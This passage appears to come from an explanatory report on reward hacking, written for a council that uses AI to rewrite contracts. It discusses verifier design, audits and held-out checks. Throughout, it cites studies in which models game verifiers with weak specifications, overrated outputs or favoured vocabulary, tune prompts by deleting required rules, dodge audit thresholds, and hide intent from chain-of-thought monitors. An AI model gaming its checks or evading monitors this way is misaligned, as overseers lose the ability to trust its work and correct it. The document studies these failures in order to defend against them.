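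For a contract, the closest equivalent of the audit is code that compares locked clauses word for word and checks that every numbered sentence has an edit. The rest of the rewrite has no formal specification.

In *Re:Form* (2025), a model wrote specifications for given code and earned a reward if the Dafny verifier found them consistent with that code. It learned to write specifications so weak that they passed trivially. The researchers added a stricter reward, which required each specification to be at least as strong as a reference version, meaning that it covered every input the reference covered and guaranteed at least as much about the result.

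A council could make the same mistake with an entailment model. If the reward checks only that the contract implies the rewrite, "The supplier has certain duties" would get full marks for almost any clause. Also checking that the rewrite implies the contract would penalise that vagueness, much as the stricter Dafny reward does.

### Penalising the tricks already found

Developers often respond to reward hacking by adding a penalty for each trick they notice. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions. Their prompt asked for reasoning in one marked section and the answer in another. Earlier work had found models that put a bare answer in the reasoning section, or wrote their reasoning outside it. The new reward is

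R_total = w_b × R_binary − w_a × P_answer − w_s × P_structural,

where R_binary scores the answer and its format, the two P terms are penalties, and the weights *w* set their relative importance. P_structural applies when the model writes too many words before the reasoning section. P_answer compares the reasoning with a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is", and applies when the similarity exceeds a threshold.

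Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning, less reward hacking and good accuracy compared with their baselines. Their rules take little compute, and a developer can easily see why an output lost marks. But each rule covers only a known trick. A model could avoid the P_answer penalty with empty reasoning that doesn't resemble the listed phrases. Sound reasoning could also be penalised for using one of those phrases to state its conclusion. The definition of R_binary also sets no score for a correct answer in the wrong format.

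A council that adds a penalty for missing sums of money, then one for missing dates, will face the same problem, because each penalty targets only one easy way to score well. The generator may still use that shortcut if it adds more elsewhere in the reward than the penalty deducts.

### A rewriter trained on its own checks

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, trained a rewriter with a reward that avoids such trade-offs. Their model rewrites worked solutions to maths problems, which are then used to train another model. The aim is to bring each solution closer to what that second model would write itself, so that it learns the maths without losing as many of its other skills.

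The reward begins with two checks. A simple rule compares the final answer with the reference. If it matches, an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides whether the reasoning is sound. Let *t* be 1 if the rewrite passes both checks and 0 otherwise. The full reward is

r = t × (1 + λ₁ × d + λ₂ × v),

where *d* is higher for wording that the original model finds likely, *v* is higher for a rewrite that differs from the other accepted versions, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. With a weighted sum, fluent wording could make up for a wrong answer. Here, a rewrite that fails either check earns nothing, however natural it sounds.

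Everything then depends on whether *t* is right. The rewriter receives the reference solution, including its final answer, so it can satisfy the rule by copying that answer, much as the model in the digit task copied the hint. Only the judge can prevent bad reasoning from being rewarded. The score *d* also resembles the likelihood bonus that Yoon and colleagues saw models game, and it lacks an upper limit like the one in CALIF. The judge and the reward for variety should discourage repetition, but the formula alone doesn't prevent it.

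After training, the same two checks determine which rewrites go into the new training set. The original solution replaces any rejected rewrite. This filter removes errors that the checks can detect, but not errors that the rewriter learned to get past them during training.

Wang and colleagues trained three models on the rewrites and compared the results with ordinary training on the original solutions. The scores below are averages across several benchmarks.

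| Model | Maths: untrained / originals / rewrites | General: untrained / originals / rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.4 / 15.4 / 15.1 | 27.3 / 22.6 / 25.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 / 21.8 / 21.1 | 45.2 / 37.3 / 43.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.6 / 15.4 / 16.5 | 40.5 / 32.8 / 37.6 |

Models trained on the rewrites learned maths about as well as models trained on the originals, and their other skills suffered less. The rewriter's reward did not include these benchmarks, so the results are good evidence against wholesale gaming. If most of the accepted rewrites had contained nonsense, the models trained on them would probably have done much worse at maths.

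The scores can't show how many accepted rewrites skip a step or contain a false one. Each model trained on 50,000 examples, and a few hundred bad ones might barely affect its average score. Some gaming might not lower the scores at all, for instance if the rewriter learned to write in a style that the judge approves too easily.

A small share of bad rewrites may not matter in training data, because no student depends on any single solution, but residents depend on the one published version of each contract. The council couldn't work out how many of those versions are wrong from a high acceptance rate, or from a survey in which most residents found the pages helpful. Someone would have to compare a sample of accepted rewrites with the signed contracts, using a check that wasn't used in training.

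## Keeping the verifier outside the reward

A *held-out verifier* is one whose verdicts nobody uses to train the generator or to choose between versions of it.

A verifier's separation from the generator depends on whether and how its verdicts reach the generator. A vendor could call a verifier "separate" on much weaker grounds, for example because it runs as a different program.

| Arrangement | How the verdicts are used | What training can do |
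|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | One model writes and scores, and training changes both abilities | Exploit the verifier's errors and alter its verdicts |
| Frozen judge in the reward | A judge with fixed weights scores the training outputs | Exploit its errors |
| Separate audit | An outside model or person scores some training outputs, and those scores enter the reward | Exploit the auditor's errors, with fewer scores to learn from |
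| Held-out verifier | The verifier can only block a finished rewrite | Nothing directly |

If a held-out verifier rejects a rewrite, an officer deals with the contract, and the rejection never goes back to the vendor as training data.

### What freezing the judge achieves

In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) compared a judge that shares weights with the generator to a frozen judge. They used image generators that can also interpret images, so the model can score its own pictures. The score was the model's logit for answering "Yes" when asked whether the picture matched the request. In one set of runs, the scoring weights changed as the generator trained. In the other, they stayed fixed, and the generator's training was otherwise the same. Three outside scorers, not used in this training, also rated the pictures.

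In all five runs with the frozen judge, the model's own score rose while the outside scores fell. The score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their descriptions, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and by 9.4 points with shared weights.

The researchers also had each judge rank a fixed set of good and bad pictures throughout training. The frozen judge preferred the good picture 81% of the time at every stage. With shared weights, the figure dropped to 63%, where chance is 50%. Freezing the judge stopped training from damaging it, but the generator still found pictures that the judge overrated. The flaws in these pictures were easy to miss. In one, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and in another, a white truck had become a van. In document rewriting, a similar failure would be a fluent contract that says the wrong party pays.

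Another self-score measured how well the model could remove noise from its own picture. Training on it barely changed the GenEval results, so self-scoring isn't always harmful. The harm came from rewarding the model's judgement of meaning, which the council would also want from an entailment model or an LLM judge.

Chen and Pan then let the judge change for the first 250 training steps, froze it, and had the outside panel score one picture in 16 instead of the judge. DPG-Bench also tests how well pictures match their descriptions.

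| Reward after the first 250 steps | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Change in the panel's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 0.495 | 76.9 | 0 |
| Frozen judge only | 0.449 | 74.5 | −0.52 |
| Frozen judge, panel scores 1 picture in 16 | 0.544 | 78.3 | +0.12 |
| The same, with both refinements | 0.602 | 81.3 | +0.34 |
| Panel scores every picture | 0.515 | 77.8 | +1.39 |

With the refinements, the judge also scored noisy versions of each picture, and the pictures whose scores had drifted most went to the panel. A few outside checks turned a loss into a gain, and did so again with a second generator, Show-o2.

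When the panel scored every picture, its own score rose the most, but scores on both benchmarks were lower than when it scored one in 16. The generator had probably begun to exploit the panel too. A generator can learn to exploit any outside check that is part of its reward, even if the check's weights are independent.

### Training the two together

Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, report a gain from sharing weights. Their model plays three roles, starting from a picture with a correct caption:

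1. As a mutator, it changes one detail of the caption, such as an object, a colour, a number or a spatial relation.
2. As a verifier, it judges whether the altered caption fits the picture and explains any mismatch.
3. As a repairer, it uses that explanation to correct the caption.
4. As a verifier again, it judges the repair.

The mutator earns reward if the verifier accepts the altered caption or rejects the repair. The repairer earns reward if the verifier accepts the repair, and more if that reverses the earlier verdict. Every reward depends on the model's own verdicts, and a verifier that accepted everything would give both roles some reward. Yet a 2-billion-parameter model improved from 83.22 to 86.85 on average across four groups of tests. The researchers didn't use the test labels for rewards or for choosing the final version, so the gain doesn't just reflect the model scoring itself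 more generously.

The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues measured whether the verifier got better at spotting mismatches, while Chen and Pan measured whether the generator's output got worse. The mutator also had far less room than an image generator to search for a judge's mistakes, because it could make only one small change to a caption already known to be right, and ordinary code discarded invalid changes.

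A vendor could use this kind of training to prepare a verifier by altering one obligation at a time in good rewrites and teaching the verifier to detect the change. The vendor would then freeze the verifier's weights and keep its verdicts away from the generator. The study doesn't test whether a generator trained against the improved verifier could still exploit it.

### How often to audit

If the vendor does let outside checks into the reward, it has to decide how many outputs to check and how heavily to penalise failures. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, borrowed this question from the economics of law enforcement. They trained small models to answer general requests, using a reward model of similar size to play the role of regulator. They used the average score from two larger reward models as a proxy for true quality. Without audits, 41% to 66% of the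 gain in reward had no matching gain in quality.

Let z_p be the small reward model's score and z_g the larger models' score, on a common scale. An answer normally earned z_p. With probability *p*, the researchers audited it, and it then earned

z_g − F × max(0, z_p − z_g − τ).

An audited answer got its true score, minus a fine if the small model had overrated it by more than a tolerance τ. The researchers varied *p* and *F* but kept p × F at 1, so rarer audits carried larger fines. Two other models then compared each trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning.

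| Answers audited | Size of fine, F | Trained model's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| All (no fine) | – | 75.7% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, because one very large fine can dominate a training step. The comparison holds the expected fine constant, but auditing 20% of answers takes ten times as much work as auditing 2%, and most of the improvement had appeared by 5%. If council officers do the auditing, 5% looks like the better choice.

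In another test, auditing only answers on which two small reward models disagreed by more than a set amount raised the preference rate to 73.1%. But the share of answers audited grew from the planned 5% to 8.2%, and each audit achieved about as much as a random one. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, as if the model were learning to avoid the audit. The evidence for that is weak, since the difference from random audits could be zero. Still, random selection has no threshold for the model to learn, which is a good reason for the council to prefer it.

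A generator under this pressure might in principle learn to write its own prompt injection, telling the grader to approve the answer. Wang and colleagues searched 46,500 outputs for text addressed to the grader and found no true instance. This is only mildly reassuring, because their reward models output a number and were not built to follow instructions. Such text would be more likely to raise a generator's reward if the grader were an LLM judge.

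Similar concerns apply to a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained against a monitor of that reasoning learned to hide their intent. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides the chain of thought from its automated graders.

### How retries bring the pressure back

A verifier that never enters training can still shape what the council publishes. Suppose the generator drops the penalty clause from every version of one contract, and the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of such versions. If the pipeline retries until something passes, up to ten times, and the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that a bad version gets through is

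1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

To keep that chance at 5% over ten attempts, the verifier could wrongly accept only about 0.5% of bad versions.

If a verifier accepts 5% of bad versions on average, retrying adds the most risk when its errors are independent. At the other extreme, it accepts every bad version of one contract in 20 and no bad version of the other 19. Retrying then adds no risk, because a bad version of that one contract would get through on the first attempt. Real verifiers probably fall in between.

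The generator will usually produce some good versions as well. Suppose the verifier accepts all of those and 5% of the bad ones. On an easy contract, where 90% of versions are good, fewer than 1% of accepted versions are bad. On a hard contract, where 5% are good, 49% of accepted versions are bad. Retrying doesn't change either share, but it makes the council more likely to publish a version of the hard contract. A rewrite that passes after nine rejections therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes at once.

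In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted any short model-written program that passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger set to find which accepted programs were wrong. Weaker models produced more false passes, so some could never match a single attempt by a stronger model, however often they retried. When wrong programs lowered the score, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all.

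The models in that study are old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones whenever the verifier makes mistakes. For the council, publishing a contract without its penalty clause is much worse than sending it to an officer. Two or three attempts seem a sensible limit. The council should measure its error rate per contract, counting all retries, instead of per attempt.

### Retries with feedback

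So far the generator has tried again without knowing why it failed. If the pipeline also passes back the verifier's objections, the attempts are no longer independent. Suppose this feedback raises the chance of accepting a bad version from 5% on the first attempt to 10% on the second and 15% on the third. The chance of accepting a bad version within three attempts is then 27%, compared with 14% if the rate had stayed at 5%.

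*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that feedback alone can produce this effect. GPT-3.5 acted as both judge and editor of 23 college application essays for five rounds. The judge gave scores and written advice, and the editor revised the essay. Both roles used the same marking guide, as did the people who later scored each version without seeing the other versions of that essay. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

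When the same model scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human scores. The gap was clear when the editor and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. GPT-4 showed less of the effect. Pan and colleagues suggest that when one model plays both roles with the same history, it gradually comes to misread the guide in the same way in both.

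This early result supports giving the council's judge a new conversation for every attempt, but later work suggests that neither a new conversation nor a new model is enough. *Verification Mirage* found that verifiers still favoured their own model's wrong answers in separate conversations. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that when judges have no reference answer, errors that fool one judge also fool judges from other model families. It also finds that "de-anchoring" the judge from the answer it is scoring can prevent these errors. The council's judge has the signed contract as a reference, which should make it harder to fool.

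### Selection and prompt tuning

The pipeline could instead generate several versions and publish the one the verifier scores highest, a method called *best-of-n*. Unlike a veto, which treats all accepted versions alike, best-of-n selects for high scores, including those the verifier gives by mistake.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares this kind of selection with training and prompt tuning. A standard measure of how far selection shifts a model's outputs is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones. For best-of-n it is at most

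log n − (n − 1)/n.

That is 1.4 for ten versions and about 4.5 for 256. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training moved the models by 112 to 261 on the same scale. Selection therefore shifts the output much less, but Wahi points out that distance doesn't measure harm. If dropping a clause is already a common mistake, a small shift can make it the usual result. A verifier that overrates every version by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays the same.

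The quality of the verifier matters a great deal, and using one from a different company than the generator doesn't make up for poor quality. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 answers, 42% of the gain in score didn't reflect better answers with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, compared with 17% with those trained on 80,000. Reward models gave slightly higher scores to generators from their own family, but this added at most 2.7 percentage points to the share of the gain that didn't reflect better answers.

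A verifier is no longer held out if the vendor uses it to choose between saved versions of the generator, called *checkpoints*. For example, the vendor might save 20 checkpoints and ship the one that the verifier accepts most often. This single choice conveys far less about the verifier than thousands of training scores, but it still favours checkpoints whose errors the verifier misses. There seems to be no published measurement of how much harm this does. The vendor should choose a checkpoint with a different check and run the held-out verifier only on that checkpoint.

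The council's own staff could also adapt the generator to the verifier without noticing, by rewording the generator's prompt whenever the verifier rejects too much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report, describes automated versions of this in contract and compliance reviews. One program repeatedly rewrote a reviewing model's prompt to satisfy an LLM judge, which compared the model's explanations with those of human reviewers. The program added vocabulary the judge favoured to every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewing model became no more precise at identifying faulty clauses.

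In another case, a data error had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The reviewing model correctly flagged the missing clauses, the judge marked its answer wrong, and the program deleted the tax rules from the prompt to raise the score. An officer who trusted the verifier could make the same change by hand.

Wahi's remedy includes a fixed set of test cases that the program never sees. The program's operator learns only the overall pass rate on them. On 100 contract-editing cases, tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. Wahi regards this as good evidence of a real improvement, but the gain on the hidden cases amounts to only two contracts. The results also come from single runs on a private system that nobody else can check. The council would need a larger hidden set, and should change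 its prompt when an officer finds a real fault in a rewrite, not when the rejection rate is too high.

### What a held-out verifier costs

Keeping the verifier's verdicts out of training wastes useful information. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, measured how much a model can learn from them. The verifier was a *gate*, an ordinary program that blocks an agent's tool calls if they break a written policy, for example by paying someone the user never named. Yu ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on AgentDojo's simulated jobs, whose data contained planted text. Yu then trained the model to favour successful runs that obeyed the policy over runs that ended in a forbidden call.

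On new jobs, the share of runs with a forbidden call fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. In a comparison where the bad examples were ordinary failures with no forbidden calls, the share fell only to 31.9%, so most of the improvement came from the gate's verdicts. The gate that supplied the training signal also counted these violations, so its count could overstate the improvement. But the benchmark records successful attacks independently, and those fell from 12.4% to 0.5%.

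Keeping the verifier out of the reward also leads to more rejections. When switched on, the gate intervened in 39.2% of the untrained model's runs and 8.8% of the trained model's. If a contract verifier behaved similarly, officers would handle about 390 rejections per thousand contracts instead of 90.

Some of Yu's improvement came from avoidance, though. Permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per hundred runs, and the share of travel jobs completed under attack fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. A contract generator trained on its verifier's rejections might similarly leave every difficult sentence in its original legal wording, because that always passes.

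The council can use some of its checks for training and hold out the rest. For example, the vendor could reward the generator for keeping every figure and locked clause, which code can check almost exactly, and keep the entailment model and the officers' readings out of the reward. This works only if the held-out checks can catch errors that the training checks miss.

A verifier also becomes less reliable over time. As Chen and Pan's generator changed, the frozen judge's correlation with the outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. When they updated the judge on new pictures it had labelled itself, each update helped less than the one before, and the best agreement fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. A held-out contract verifier should decline more slowly, because the generator isn't training against it, but it will still become less reliable when the vendor changes the underlying model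 or suppliers adopt a new style of contract. The council then needs officers, rather than the verifier, to label new examples.

### Testing the verifier on the untrained model's work

The verifier will wrongly reject some outputs, and the council can find many of these errors before it relies on the verdicts. Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's recorded runs through the gate and looking for jobs that the model did correctly but the gate would have blocked. Each refusal includes the rule that triggered it, so a developer can see what to fix.

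The gate flagged 71 of 570 successful runs. In 26 of those, it had blocked the action the user requested. For example, one rule blocked legitimate payments in a banking job. Yu trained the model without fixing the faulty rules, so it never received those 26 runs as good examples.

For the council, the equivalent would be a few hundred rewrites that the generator produced before it was trained on any verifier, and that officers checked against the contracts and approved. Running them through the verifier takes minutes. Each rejection either catches an error the officers missed or is wrong, such as objecting to "four weeks" in place of "28 days".

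The rewrites have to come from the untrained generator because a trained one may have stopped producing whatever the verifier wrongly refuses. If the generator has learned never to write "four weeks", its rewrites won't expose the faulty rule. Replaying good rewrites also can't show whether the verifier accepts bad ones, so the council needs a second set with known faults. It should run both sets again whenever it relaxes a rule, because a change that lets "four weeks" through might also let through a rewrite that omits the deadline.
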